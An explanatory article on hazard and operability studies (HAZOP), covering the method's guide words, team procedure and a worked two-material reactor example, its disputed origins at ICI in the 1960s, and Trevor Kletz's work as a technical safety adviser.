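# The origins of hazard and operability studies (HAZOP), Trevor Kletz's part in them, and their use beyond chemical plants

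## What a hazard and operability study is

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a structured review in which a small team examines a design piece by piece, looking for ways it could depart from what its designers meant it to do. The team combines a short list of words, such as "no", "more" and "reverse", with properties of each piece, such as the flow in a pipe. For "no flow", the team asks what could cause it, what would follow, and whether anything in the design already guards against it.

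Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a British company, developed HAZOP in the 1960s, according to IChemE's *Effective revalidation of risk assessments*, a guide from the Institution of Chemical Engineers. Teams first used it on plants that process fluids, and now also use it on railways, medical devices, software and administrative procedures. BSI's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001), the British Standards Institution's printing of an international standard, includes those uses. The International Electrotechnical Commission replaced that edition with IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), which mainly changed the terminology and one of the worked cases.

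The name covers both hazards, which are potential sources of harm, and operability problems, which make a plant hard to run or spoil its product but may not hurt anyone. Lihou argues in *Hazard & Operability Studies* that finding operability problems usually brings the greater benefit. He quotes a production manager who, in twenty years, had never seen a new plant start up with as few problems as one that had been through a study. This is weak evidence, because it is one manager's recollection, retold by a supplier of HAZOP software. According to BSI, studies generally look for both kinds of problem, though a study confined to hazards takes less time and effort.

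### The terms

The design intent is what a piece of plant should do, stated precisely enough for someone to recognise a departure from it. In an example from Lihou, a pump drives cooling water round a loop of pipe, and the intent is to circulate water continuously, at a given starting temperature and a given number of litres per hour. Some of an intent may be unwritten. For example, the designer assumes a certain working life for a pipe, so corrosion that would shorten that life is also a departure.

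The loop is the node, meaning the section of the system the team examines at one time. A node can also be a vessel or a step in a written procedure. BSI, which calls a node a "part", advises small nodes where the system is complex or the hazard severe, and larger ones elsewhere to speed up the work. A parameter is a property of the node that can depart from the intent, such as flow, temperature, pressure or level. The standards used "element" and "characteristic" in 2001 and "property" in 2016. "Parameter" is plainer, and Mocellin, De Tommaso and colleagues use it in *Experimental methods in chemical engineering* for the flows, levels and temperatures of a process.

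A guide word is a prompt, such as "no", that combines with a parameter, such as "flow", to give a deviation from the design intent, in this case "no flow". If a pump fails and water stops circulating, the stopped circulation is the deviation and the pump failure is its cause. A blocked pipe would produce the same deviation. Mocellin and colleagues sort causes into hardware, software (meaning specifications, instructions and procedures), human, and external causes such as natural events.

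The consequence is what results from the deviation. A safeguard is anything already in the design that prevents the deviation or limits its consequences, such as a relief valve, an alarm, or a routine inspection that someone actually carries out. An action is what the team asks somebody to do when the safeguards are inadequate.

BSI gives seven basic guide words.

| Guide word | Meaning | Example in a plant |
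|---|---|---|
| No (or not) | Complete negation of the intent | No flow |
| More | Quantitative increase | Higher temperature |
| Less | Quantitative decrease | Lower temperature |
| As well as | Qualitative addition: something extra is present or happens | Impurities in the fluid |
| Part of | Qualitative reduction: only some of the intent happens | Only part of a fluid transfer takes place |
| Reverse | Logical opposite of the intent | Fluid flows backwards |
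| Other than | Complete substitution | The wrong material arrives |

Four more guide words, "early", "late", "before" and "after", deal with timing and sequence. A team may add its own if it settles the list before the examination begins. Guide words and parameters form a grid, and some cells stay empty because the combination makes no sense. Lihou's example is "no temperature", which would mean absolute zero.

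### The team and one pass of the procedure

BSI recommends a team of at least four people and rarely more than seven, since a larger team works more slowly. The study leader should have training and experience in the method and no close ties to the design team. Before the first meeting, the leader collects the drawings, makes sure any gaps in them are filled, proposes the guide words and sends the package to the team. For a process plant, the main drawing is the piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows the vessels, pipes, valves and instruments.

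In the meetings, the leader steers the discussion and sums up each result. The recorder writes down the hazards, problems and actions, and needs enough technical knowledge to follow the discussion. Sometimes the leader does this job too. The designer explains how the system works and how a given deviation could arise in it. The user, who on a plant would be someone from operations, explains what the deviation would mean in practice. BSI treats the designer's and user's viewpoints as indispensable. Specialists and maintenance staff join when needed.

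One pass runs as follows.

1. The leader picks a node and marks it on the drawing. Someone explains its design intent, and the team agrees on it.
2. The leader picks a parameter and a guide word. The team asks whether the resulting deviation is credible and, if it is not, goes on to the next guide word.
3. For a credible deviation, the team looks for causes, including ones that seem unlikely at first.
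4. The team works out the consequences as though no safeguard existed.
5. The team then lists the safeguards and judges whether they are enough.
6. If they are not, the team agrees on an action, and the recorder notes it with the name of the person responsible.
7. The team repeats this for every remaining guide word and parameter, after which the leader marks the node as finished and opens the next.

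The fourth step is easy to skip, but Lihou shows why a team should not. Suppose that a valve could close by itself, setting off an alarm in the control room. The team may be tempted to write "minimal consequences" because of the alarm. If they ignore the alarm and work out what would physically happen, they may find that the closed valve raises the pressure upstream until something leaks, with a risk of fire unless somebody reopens the valve within three minutes, which makes an on-screen alarm look like poor protection.

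Finding solutions is a secondary aim of the study. When a team does propose them, Lihou advises trying to remove the cause before trying to reduce the consequences. If dirt could block a strainer ahead of a pump, the team might keep dirt out of the tank, or ask whether the pump needs a strainer, before adding a gauge to warn of the blockage. He warns against adding instruments by habit, because even a simple one costs at least twice its purchase price over its life, and operators who do not understand a protective device sometimes disable it.

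Teams keep records in one of two styles. Recording by exception, which was usual in the early days, covers only the problems and the actions. Full recording covers every combination the team tried, including those that revealed no problem. It creates more paperwork, but it gives outsiders evidence that the study was thorough and helps people check later whether a modification affects a deviation that the first team thought harmless. The leader rarely has the authority to ensure that the actions are carried out, so BSI advises the project to give that responsibility to someone suitably senior before the study starts.

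### A worked example: materials A and B

BSI illustrates the method with a simple plant, adapted from the original published guide. Two pumps continuously move materials A and B from their tanks into a reactor, where they combine to form a product, C. The reactor must always contain more A than B, because the mixture may explode if B exceeds A. The example leaves out temperature, pressure, stirring and much else that a real study would cover.

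The node is the line from tank A to the reactor, including pump A. Its design intent is to transfer A continuously, at a greater rate than B. The table applies the seven guide words to the flow of A. A "trip" is a device that shuts something down automatically.

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No flow of A | Empty tank, stopped pump or blocked line | Explosion | None | Fit a low-flow alarm and a trip that stops pump B; consider the same for a low level in tank A |
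| More | Flow of A too high | Wrong pump, or wrong size of impeller in the pump | Possibly a lower yield; product contains a large excess of A | None | Check the pump's flow before the plant goes into service |
| Less | Flow of A too low | Partly blocked line, leak or weak pump | Explosion | None | Same alarm and trip as for "no" |
| As well as | Another substance flows along with A | Contaminated delivery | Not known | Staff analyse every tanker before it unloads | Check the operating procedure |
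| Part of | A flows only part of the time | Air-lock in the line | A may fall below B for short periods: possible explosion | None | Make sure that the low-flow trip reacts quickly enough |
| Reverse | Material flows from the reactor to tank A | Pressure in the reactor higher than at the pump's outlet | Contamination of tank A | None | Consider a non-return valve |
| Other than | A different material flows | Wrong material in tank A | Depends on the material | Staff check the identity of each tanker's contents | None; the team accepts the position |

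"No" and "less" lead to the same danger and remedy. "More" is an operability problem because the plant wastes A without causing an explosion. BSI's worksheet has no entry for "part of", and the row in the table adapts a case that Lihou puts under an extra guide word, "fluctuation". If A were a mixture, "part of" could also mean that an ingredient is missing. BSI advises teams to list every sensible interpretation when there are several.

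BSI's worksheet also applies the guide words to the destination of A, and this changes the remedy in the first row. A leaking line sends A to the ground as well as to the reactor. A flow sensor upstream of the leak would register normal flow even though some of A never reaches the reactor, which is a good reason for BSI's instruction to place the sensor as close to the reactor as possible. A fractured line sends A somewhere other than the reactor, so the trip has to stop pump B quickly enough to prevent the explosion.

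Even when all seven rows are complete, the team has covered only part of the danger. Too much B is as bad as too little A, and the team will consider that deviation only at the next node, the line from tank B, when it asks about "more flow".

### Hazan, FMEA and fault trees

The A and B study ends with a list of problems but doesn't estimate how likely the explosion is. Analysts estimate that in a hazan, ICI's name for hazard analysis (now called quantitative risk assessment). They take a known hazard, estimate its likelihood and consequences, calculate the risk and compare it with set criteria. The cover of NSW Department of Planning's *Hazardous Industry Planning Advisory Paper No 6 Hazard Analysis* (2011) shows this sequence. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts start from the ways each component can fail and work forward to the effects on the system. In fault-tree analysis,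 they start from an unwanted event already identified and work backward to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

A HAZOP team starts with a deviation, then works back to its causes and forward to its consequences. HAZOP combines well with other methods. The British Standards Institution (BSI) suggests a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) where a study shows that one item of equipment is critical, and a fault tree where several deviations might coincide or someone needs a figure for their likelihood.

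### What the method takes for granted

The British Standards Institution (BSI) lists HAZOP's limitations but not its assumptions. Four can be inferred from the published guides. The system must divide into parts through which a team can trace deviations, and somebody must be able to state what each part is intended to do. The team must know enough to link causes to consequences, and the design must stay the same after the review.

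Deviations can only be identified against an intent, so BSI tells teams to draw the nodes so that they can define an intent for each. It also warns that the value of a study depends on how complete and accurate the design description is. Written intents tend to cover normal running and leave out voltage surges, severe vibration and ageing, so the team has to add these itself. Verifying the intent is outside the scope of the study, although the leader should make sure it is sound enough for the work to proceed. A team may therefore find nothing wrong with a system that does exactly what a mistaken intent prescribes.

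Dividing the process into nodes makes the study manageable, but BSI notes that a deviation in one node may have its cause in another, so a local remedy may leave that cause in place. Teams can address this by following the implications of each deviation forward from node to node, but BSI concedes that they often don't. Primatech, a consultancy, adds "global nodes" that represent the whole process, so that teams can consider events such as floods and power cuts, which affect many nodes at once. The team will not examine anything missing from the drawing, because it belongs to no node.

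Sources differ on how well HAZOP finds unfamiliar hazards. Lihou holds that the guide words push a team beyond its experience, giving it a good chance of finding problems new to that type of plant. Wu and Lind (2017), in *Combining empirical knowledge and first principles qualitative and quantitative models in HAZOP*, a review from the Technical University of Denmark, are more doubtful. They argue that where expert judgement defines the hazards, there is no systematic way to ensure that all are found, and that hazards nobody has met before are hard to identify. Both can be right, because the two claims concern different steps. Any team that follows the list will consider "less flow", but somebody must know what an excess of B does to see that less flow could cause an explosion. Mocellin and colleagues find the same weakness in university laboratories, where the outcome of an experiment may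 be unclear beforehand and few people have experience of the method.

Finally, a study describes the design the team examined. BSI says the best time for it is just before the design is frozen, when there is enough detail to answer the questions, and calls for a system to assess every later change throughout the plant's life. IEC adds that the completed study must match the final design intent and should be reviewed regularly. BSI also warns of "creeping change", the slow accumulation of alterations in a working plant. Periodic review is practical for a plant that changes occasionally. Mocellin and colleagues describe researchers who frequently change both their reagents and their operating conditions, which makes such review much less practical. They recommend a less onerous method for these changes, since a master's student with under two years to finish cannot take part in dozens of HAZOP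 revisions.

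## How the method grew out of work study at ICI, 1960 to 1968

### Process safety before HAZOP

Chemical companies looked for hazards in new designs before HAZOP existed. In *An Approach to the Problems of Process Hazards in Plant Design*, Thackara, Robb and Hall-Craggs explained to a 1960 symposium of the Institution of Chemical Engineers how their employer, Thomas Hedley, did it. Thomas Hedley was the British subsidiary of Procter & Gamble, which made soap, detergents and edible fats in more than thirty factories. Procter & Gamble had set up a process safety department to work alongside its designers, and Thomas Hedley had adopted the same system.

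The department first examined the materials and the chemistry, looking for substances that heat up violently when mixed, dust that a spark could ignite, and pressures above normal operating levels. It did this early because the findings could lead designers to move a section of plant into the open air or put blast walls around it. Once the designers had finished the flow chart, a process safety engineer studied it in detail and filled in a hazard sheet wherever he saw a hazard. The sheet identified the equipment, gave its maximum allowable pressure or vacuum, and listed the hazards. It also had space for ratings, protective devices and calculations.

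The engineer used a checklist to find hazards. Its entries under over-pressure included ruptured coils in tanks, trapped liquid that expands as it warms, chemical reactions and pump pressure. He also considered operating mistakes. He rated each hazard from 1 to 3 for likelihood and from A to C for seriousness, and the company used both ratings to decide whether to fit protection or rely on good operation.

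| | 1: Likely | 2: Possible | 3: Remote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Very serious | Protect | Protect | Protect |
| B: Serious | Protect | Protect | Rely on good operation |
| C: Less serious | Protect | Rely on good operation | Rely on good operation |

Opening one valve to a source of pressure counted as likely, and the failure of a pressure vessel full of gas counted as very serious. If opening one valve could burst such a vessel, the hazard was an A1 and the company guarded against it wherever practicable. The scheme worked best for over-pressure. Fire and explosion called for more judgement because they almost always rated an A and were hard to guard against completely. The scheme resembles hazan in separating likelihood from seriousness, but the engineer chose between broad classes instead of calculating a frequency.

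The department also inspected every protective device before start-up. Each factory's safety engineer reviewed later alterations and made a new study of every part of the factory every four years. Thackara and colleagues believed that the programme revealed the less obvious hazards and made financial sense, partly because a more reliable plant needs less standby equipment. They were describing their own company's work and gave no figures.

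The weak point was the search for hazards. Thackara and colleagues knew that a hazard must be found before anyone can guard against it, and they reported that normal engineering checks did not reveal the hazards of unfamiliar plants. Checklists were also limited, because they contain only what their compilers already know. Royer, a chemical engineer writing in a French reference work, says the construction codes and safety reviews of the time grew out of past events. He considers HAZOP new because it looked for malfunctions in advance, by going systematically through the ways a process could deviate.

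The plant that mixes materials A and B shows the difference. The early study of the materials would probably have established that too much B is dangerous. But an engineer checking the line that carries A for sources of over-pressure and fire would have found little, because a low flow does no harm to the line itself. The explosion would happen in the reactor. An alert engineer might have connected the low flow with the explosion anyway, but the headings in the 1960 paper would not have led him to do so.

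### Larger plants and bad start-ups

In the 1960s, companies were building much larger plants than their staff had run before, often operating at higher temperatures and pressures, so experience became a less reliable guide. *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* (Crawley, 2018), a paper for the method's fiftieth anniversary, describes two expensive failures at ICI in this period. One plant, Para-xylene IV, took about three years to reach full capacity. The other made vinyl acetate, and ICI shut it down permanently in 1967 or 1968, within six months of starting it up.

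Crawley does not explain what went wrong at either plant, so we cannot tell from his account whether a HAZOP would have prevented the trouble. But the financial stakes for the company are clear, since a plant that runs below capacity for three years ties up a great deal of money even if nobody is hurt.

### Critical examination

The technique ICI turned to came from work study, the analysis of jobs to find more efficient ways of doing them. One branch, method study, deals with how people do a job, and the other measures how long it takes. ICI had a strong tradition in the subject. Managers-Net's *Method Study* credits Russell Currie of ICI with the basic procedure, which has six steps: select the work, record it, examine it, develop a better method, install that method and maintain it. Gaafar's university lecture slides give a longer, eight-step version, in which "examine" means challenging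 the purpose, place, sequence and method of the work.

That step is critical examination, which Belludi (2007) summarises in *How to Examine a Process and Ask the Right Questions*, drawing on a management handbook by Michael Armstrong. The examiner asks what people do, how, when, where and why they do it, and who does it. The examiner then uses the answers to ask whether anyone needs to do it at all and, if so, whether there is a better way.

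The questions form a grid. Each row covers one aspect of the work, and the columns give, in order, the present arrangement, the reason for it, and the alternatives. The examiner then chooses what to do. The table below applies the grid, with invented answers, to the line that carries A to the reactor.

| Question | Present design | Why? | What else? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the line achieve? | It supplies A continuously | A and B combine to form C | Buy C from another company |
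| How? | A pump drives A through a pipe | The tank stands lower than the reactor | Raise the tank and let A run down |
| When? | A and B arrive together | The process is continuous | Put in all the A, then add B |
| Where? | From tank A to the reactor | The storage area is some way off | Store A beside the reactor |
| Who starts it? | An operator | Somebody must check the tank first | Start the pump automatically |

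The answers in the last column are proposals. Some would make the plant cheaper, and one would remove the pump. Someone would still have to judge whether each proposal was safe, because the grid does not test them.

Elliott and Owen, of ICI's Mond Division, applied this kind of questioning to process design in a 1968 paper. Lihou reports in *The Role of Hazops in Getting It Right First Time*, written about two decades later, that they asked "what", "how", "when" and "where", and added "why" to stimulate further thought. His list omits "who", perhaps because a designer settles the pipes and vessels before anyone decides who will run them. Elliott and Owen's paper was mainly about choosing a good design, but near the end they suggested using the same structured questions in hazard surveys.

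### From alternatives to deviations

Changing the last column of the grid turns critical examination into HAZOP. The team still begins by stating what the line should do, but then asks what else might happen there unintentionally, instead of what else the designer might choose.

The two methods can produce the same answer but use it differently. Asked when else A could arrive, somebody may say "after B". In a critical examination this is a proposal about the order of filling, and the team considers whether it would be cheaper or simpler. In a HAZOP it is a deviation that leaves the reactor containing B and no A, which may explode, so the team asks what could delay A, such as an empty tank or a pump that somebody forgot to start. In the row headed "how", an examiner who asks how else A could move may suggest gravity, while a HAZOP team may realise that when the pump stops, the pressure in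 the reactor could push the contents back up the line.

None of the five rows of older questions is about quantity, though a good examiner would no doubt raise it under "what". The guide words "more" and "less" make the team consider quantity on every line, which matters because a small change in the amount can turn normal running into an accident on a continuous plant. The list of guide words is also fixed, so the team can tell when it has finished with a line. It could not be sure of that if it had to think of every alternative.

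Crawley still regards HAZOP as a variation of method study, in which the team challenges a "word picture" of what the process should achieve. He sees the similarity most clearly in studies of written procedures, where the team examines a sequence of human actions, as work-study engineers did. One such study, done for the 2015 edition of the Institution of Chemical Engineers' guide to HAZOP, concluded that the original procedure was itself dangerous.

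The change had a drawback, because a team that looks only for deviations from a design does not question the design itself. Lihou complains that studies which follow the classical sequence slavishly often fail to ask whether a feature is a sensible idea. By the time the piping and instrumentation diagram exists, he adds, the project often cannot afford to change the concept. He recommends an earlier study of each major item of equipment, which he compares to the work of Elliott and Owen. The team asks what the item should achieve, how it might fail to do so, what could cause each failure, how to prevent those causes, and why this is the best way to achieve the aim.

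One of his examples is the chlorination of drinking water. The aim is to kill bacteria and leave enough chlorine to deal with later contamination in the reservoir. The process can fail by leaving bacteria in the reservoir, perhaps because the water was unexpectedly dirty or the chlorine reacted with something else in it, or by sending customers too much chlorine. These are deviations, as in HAZOP, but the last of the five questions belongs to critical examination. An ordinary HAZOP team still asks something like it whenever it considers whether the plant needs a troublesome item at all.

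### The phenol plant study

According to *Trevor Kletz*, Flavell-While's profile in *The Chemical Engineer*, critical examination was popular at ICI in the 1960s as a way of examining management decisions. Ken Gee, a production manager, decided to try it on the design of a new plant to make phenol, an industrial chemical used in resins and plastics. The plant belonged to the Heavy Organic Chemicals Division in north-east England, and its design team was the first at ICI to use the method in this way.

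The study took three days a week for four months, or about fifty days of meetings. Flavell-While's wording suggests that Gee did the examining himself. *Safety first* (2016), an article in C&I, the magazine of the Society of Chemical Industry, describes a team of three but does not name them. If all three attended throughout, the study took about 150 days of staff time. The team was smaller than the minimum of four that BSI later recommended.

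The two articles differ slightly on what happened in the meetings. Flavell-While mentions only critical examination, applied to every aspect of the plant. In C&I's account, the team began with a critical examination of the whole process, then took the important step of looking for possible deviations and their consequences. Neither article mentions guide words. The team may have worked out an early version of them, or it may have found the deviations by using the existing critical examination questions in a new way.

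Flavell-While reports that the study revealed many potential hazards and operating problems that nobody would have foreseen otherwise. Neither she nor C&I describes any of them or says how many there were. Whether they would otherwise have gone unnoticed is hard to assess, because ICI did not have a second team check the same design in the ordinary way. Some might have emerged during detailed design or when operators first started the plant. It is safer to conclude that people at ICI thought the exercise worth repeating despite its cost.

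Trevor Kletz, who became the method's best-known advocate, later called the phenol study the first recognisable HAZOP. At the time of the study, he was too busy running existing plants to take much interest in it.

### The boiler plant trial, and the dispute over dates and names

Crawley also traces the method to the phenol plant, but he dates that work to 1964 and considers a 1968 trial the decisive moment. That year, he writes, ICI tested the fully developed method on the boiler plant of Olefines V, a new unit in the same field of heavy organic chemicals. Ron Fawcett and Frank Mitchell, who he says had a background in work study, chaired the study. He calls them "the real instigators" of HAZOP and regrets that so few people have heard of them.

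Other writers give other dates. Rausand (2005) says in lecture slides that ICI laid the basis for the method in 1963, using critical examination. That is the year people usually associate with Kletz's account. Royer says ICI invented the method in 1965. In a recent Chemical Processing podcast, *Henry David Thoreau of Process Safety*, one speaker credits the four-month study to someone else, an ICI engineer called Lawley.

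| Account | Date | Event | People named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flavell-While, from Kletz | None | Study of the phenol plant | Ken Gee |
| C&I | Early 1960s | Study of the phenol plant | None |
| Rausand | 1963 | Basis laid, from critical examination | None |
| Crawley | 1964 | Method study of the phenol plant | None |
| Royer | 1965 | Invention by ICI | None |
| Crawley | 1968 | Trial on the Olefines V boiler plant | Ron Fawcett, Frank Mitchell |
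| Chemical Processing | None | Four-month study of a plant design | Lawley |

None of these accounts comes from somebody who says he sat in the phenol meetings. Kletz comes closest, since he worked for ICI at the time and knew Gee, but he was describing other people's work in an autobiography written decades later. *In Memory of Trevor Kletz*, a tribute from the Safety and Reliability Society (SaRS), also says that others in ICI developed HAZOP from the "critical analysis" of plant design, but it takes this from the same autobiography. C&I's article lists Flavell-While's profile and a paper by Kletz among its references, and its writer joined ICI only in the early 1970s. All three sources probably go back to Kletz, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

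Crawley's account looks more independent than the others because it includes names and a trial that they leave out. But it is not clearly first-hand either, since he cites an earlier work for both the 1964 start and the 1968 trial, and he was writing half a century after the events.

Most of the dates are compatible. A four-month study could easily have begun in late 1963 and ended in 1964, or Gee could have made his decision in one year and held the meetings in the next. The 1968 date refers to a different event, the first trial of a finished method. Royer's date of 1965 fits neither event, and he does not connect it with a particular plant or person, so there is little reason to prefer it. He records that Lawley was the first to publish the method, in 1974, so the podcast's speaker probably confused Lawley, the engineer who published HAZOP, with the manager who started it.

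The disagreement over credit also depends on what counts as a HAZOP. Gee started it with the phenol plant if the term covers any systematic search of a design for hazards and operating problems using questions taken from work study, but Fawcett and Mitchell may have the better claim if it must include the guide words. Chairing the first trial does not show that they devised the method, however, and Crawley does not say which parts were theirs. He attributes most of its later development to other people in ICI. Mitchell or Fawcett could also have been one of the three people on the phenol team, which would reconcile the two stories, but none of the accounts places either man there.

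Elliott and Owen's paper came from ICI's Mond Division in 1968, several years after the phenol study in the Heavy Organic Chemicals Division. Lihou treats the paper as a statement of HAZOP's true origin in method study. If the two engineers were still only suggesting structured questions for hazard surveys, the Heavy Organic Chemicals Division's experience was perhaps not widely known inside ICI. The paper is good evidence of how ICI engineers thought about critical examination at the time, but it does not show that HAZOP began in Mond Division.

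HAZOP began in ICI's Heavy Organic Chemicals division, which specialised in large continuous plants, and this affected what the method was good at. Crawley says that its original purpose was to examine such a plant in its steady state. Asking about "no flow" or "more flow" makes sense on a line that should carry the same flow all day. A batch process, in which operators fill a vessel, heat it and empty it, needs a separate examination of each step. Crawley recalls that in the 1980s teams tended to study batch plants as though they were continuous and missed many of the possible outcomes. Without the causes of the two failures he describes, nobody can say which kind of study would have helped. Both came to light after start-up, which makes the focus on steady running a little odd, but a fault in steady running can also leave a plant short of its capacity.

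### Whether operability or safety came first

The order of events suggests that operability was the first motive. ICI's worst accidents of the decade came after Gee tried the method in the phenol study in 1963 or 1964, so they cannot have prompted that study. C&I dates the serious fires, all fatal, to 1965, 1966 and 1967. Flavell-While writes that five people died in three years at one site, the North Tees Works, and that such accidents led the company to create the post of technical safety adviser, which Kletz took up in 1968. These deaths help to explain why ICI wanted the method by the end of the decade.

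The vinyl acetate plant also failed too late to have influenced Gee. Para-xylene IV may have failed early enough, since Crawley names it as the first trouble to follow the rapid increase in scale. He presents the two failures together as the reason something had to be done, and in his account the problem was that the plants did not work.

The choice of critical examination also suggests that the method's original aim was broader than finding hazards. The technique was a way of improving a job or a design, and ICI had used it on management decisions, which seldom involved physical danger. ICI's early name for the new method, "operability study", did not mention hazards.

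This does not prove that Gee was indifferent to safety. Later, as production director, he convinced the board that it needed someone with a technical background to concentrate on safety. The industry was already worried about process hazards, as the 1960 symposium shows. A production manager with a new phenol plant to run also had little reason to separate the two aims, because the same questions uncover both kinds of problem.

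## What Trevor Kletz contributed

### An advocate, not the inventor

People often credit Trevor Kletz with inventing HAZOP. A speaker on the Chemical Processing podcast, for example, says that his writings "introduced concepts like HAZOP studies". Kletz denied inventing it, and his denial is easy to believe because he could have kept the credit. He was running other plants when Ken Gee's team studied the phenol design, and Flavell-While quotes him as saying that he became "an enthusiastic advocate of HAZOP" later, when he took a full-time safety job. In *How We Changed the Safety Culture*, Kletz (2006) likewise treats HAZOP as a method that ICI already had when he started that job.

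Kletz (1922–2013) studied chemistry at Liverpool University and joined ICI's research laboratories at Billingham, in north-east England, in 1944. After seven years he moved into production, where he ran plants making iso-octane, acetone and tar acids. The iso-octane plant was twelve years old, and its foremen had seen everything that could go wrong, so they managed without up-to-date written instructions. In 1955 Kletz also became part-time safety officer at one of ICI's works. He mainly removed obvious mechanical hazards and ordered protective clothing, and he found the job dull.

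### Why ICI wanted a technical safety adviser

ICI was slow to notice that its plants were becoming more dangerous. Managers watched the lost-time accident rate, which counts injuries that keep people off work. Most of these injuries come from slips, falls and accidents with hand tools. The rate stayed low through the 1960s while deaths from fires, explosions and toxic leaks increased. Kletz recalls that each major division treated its first serious fire or explosion as an isolated event, began to have doubts after the second, and accepted only after the third that something was fundamentally wrong.

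The third and worst of the fatal fires in the Heavy Organic Chemicals Division, where Kletz worked, happened in 1967. A fitter took a cover off a large pump to repair it, but someone had left the valve on the inlet side open. Oil came out and caught fire because it was above the temperature at which it ignites by itself. Nobody had fitted slip-plates, the solid plates that seal off a pipe during maintenance. Kletz (1976), in *Some Accidents Which Have Recurred After Ten or More Years*, found that an ICI report had recommended slip-plates in 1928, after a gas explosion killed a man at Billingham. The practice had since died out, and nobody knew when or why.

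Until then the company had left safety to "elderly foremen, retired army officers and graduates in non-technical subjects", as Kletz puts it. The division's board now wanted a scientist or engineer who knew the technology. Kletz's superiors asked him to write the job description. His boss said it specified "one Trevor Kletz", and he started on 1 January 1968. He concentrated on process accidents and left everyday injuries to the existing safety officers. C&I calls him the first technical safety adviser in ICI, but he covered only one division, with about 10,000 of ICI's 120,000 employees in Britain. His group never had more than eight members, including the secretaries.

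### Persuasion without authority

Kletz could advise managers but not give them orders. After the fires he had the board's full support, and ICI's culture let staff do a great deal without asking permission. If he announced a plan at a meeting, somebody would express doubts and the chairman would call for further thought, so he acted first and reported afterwards. For example, he persuaded individual design engineers to include flammable gas detectors. In time this became normal practice, and the division wrote it into its design codes.

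Kletz distrusted long policy statements, and in ICI's newsletter number 69 he wrote that the division's safety policy was "not what we say but what we do". He later discovered that this freedom also let people stop doing things on their own initiative, and some of his innovations lapsed after he retired.

Kletz's main method of persuasion was group discussion. In *Safety Newsletter Number 1*, he drew the idea from schools where children learned by finding things out in small groups. Managers could hardly learn safety by causing accidents at their own plants, but they could discuss past ones, and he had about fifty cases ready, with slides.

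For fourteen years, Kletz held these half-day discussions almost every week. Twelve to twenty managers and engineers usually attended, all voluntarily. Kletz briefly described an accident and showed slides of the damage. The group then questioned him as if they were investigating the accident, and he answered for the operators, the manager, the designer and the technical experts. He answered truthfully but volunteered nothing. Once the group had the facts, they decided how to prevent a repetition, and in 1976 Kletz reminded those who had attended that the recommendations were "yours, not mine". Discussing a major accident took at least an hour, although people could have read the same information in ten minutes. Kletz thought the time well spent because people remember recommendations they have worked out themselves.

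A HAZOP meeting works in a similar way, except that the team starts from something that has not happened yet.

The newsletter reached people who could not attend. In *Safety Newsletter Introduction*, Kletz recalls sending the first issue to about 30 colleagues in 1968, but in ICI's *Safety Newsletter No. 100*, written in 1977, he put the number at sixteen. The 1977 figure is probably more reliable because he gave it closer to the event. Circulation had reached 2,500 by 1977 and was several thousand when he retired in 1982. Readers included managers and foremen throughout ICI, as well as people at other companies, universities and the safety regulator. The newsletters, including those that Kletz's successor wrote until October 1983, are now available through IChemE's *Safety and Loss Prevention* page.

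ICI allowed Kletz to tell competitors about its mistakes partly because he believed that anyone with information that might prevent accidents had a moral duty to share it. The practical reasons were that other companies sent reports of their own accidents in return, that knowing what ICI did might encourage them to spend as much on safety, and that the public tended to judge the whole industry by its worst member. Kletz rewrote each report to bring out its lesson and generally did not say where the accident had happened.

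### Hazan and the risks nobody had noticed

Kletz could not deal with every process risk at once, so he needed a way to rank them. He chose hazan, which the UK Atomic Energy Authority was already using, and made it the subject of his first substantial safety paper in 1971. For each hazardous job he estimated the fatal accident rate, which is the number of deaths in 100 million working hours. This is roughly how many people in a group of 1,000 would die in accidents at work if each worked 100,000 hours in a lifetime. He based the estimates on past accidents where he could, and otherwise calculated them from the failure rates of components. He then concentrated on the jobs with the highest rates.

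Flavell-While reports that Kletz also set numerical safety targets without seeking his superiors' approval. In ICI's *Safety Newsletter No.91* (September 1976), Kletz explained that hazan helped people decide which risks needed immediate action and which they could leave, at least for now.

Some invented figures for the plant that mixes A and B show how the calculation works and where it can go wrong. Suppose one operator is always beside the reactor and an explosion would kill him. Pump A stops once a year, and the reactor will then explode unless pump B stops too. Either of two independent low-flow trips should stop pump B, and each fails one time in 100. Both fail together once in 10,000 stops, so the explosion should happen once in 10,000 years. That is one death in about 88 million hours, or a fatal accident rate of 1.1.

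Suppose the line carrying A also breaks once in 500 years, at a point beyond both flow sensors. The sensors would register a normal flow, neither trip would act, and the reactor would explode. The true fatal accident rate would be about 24, more than twenty times the calculated figure. Better data on the pump and the trips would not reveal the error, because the calculation left out the broken line.

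Kletz considered the failure to identify every hazard probably the most serious weakness of hazan. Analysts who missed hazards were wasting effort on calculating some risks more and more accurately "while greater risks remained unseen". Hazards therefore had to be identified first, and his group adopted HAZOP as its preferred method. Bert Lawley, an expert leader of HAZOP teams, joined the group.

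A fatal accident in 1968, soon after Kletz's appointment, shows how people can overlook a hazard they see regularly. A tank held a product that melts at about 100°C, and its vent was an unheated hole three inches across. The staff knew the vent was liable to block, but they regarded this as an inconvenience. Before filling the tank, operators blew compressed air through the inlet pipe, as usual, to check that it was clear. The vent was blocked, and the air was at about fifteen times the tank's design pressure. The end of the tank blew off and killed two men working nearby.

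Hazan could not have helped here, because nobody would have asked for a calculation about what seemed only an inconvenience. A HAZOP team might have found the danger by asking what could cause "more pressure" in the tank, but somebody would still have had to compare the air pressure with the strength of the tank.

### What Kletz told ICI about operability studies

In the newsletters Kletz also argued for HAZOP, which ICI then generally called an operability study, over checklists. In *Must Plant Modifications Lead to Accidents?*, Kletz (1976) reviewed accidents that had followed changes to plants and concluded that people had known how to prevent them but had not seen the hazards or asked the right questions. He thought a checklist was a poor remedy because people keep adding items until it is so long that they stop using it. HAZOP's short list of guide words avoided this problem.

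Kletz did not recommend a full study of every small change, because a plant could not assemble a team each time. But a simple change can have serious results. After one ICI design was complete, engineers realised that cold ethylene vapour from a tank's vent stack might drift down to the ground and catch fire. Someone suggested blowing steam up the stack to disperse the vapour. Water from the steam ran down the stack, met the cold vapour and froze, which blocked the stack and ruptured the tank.

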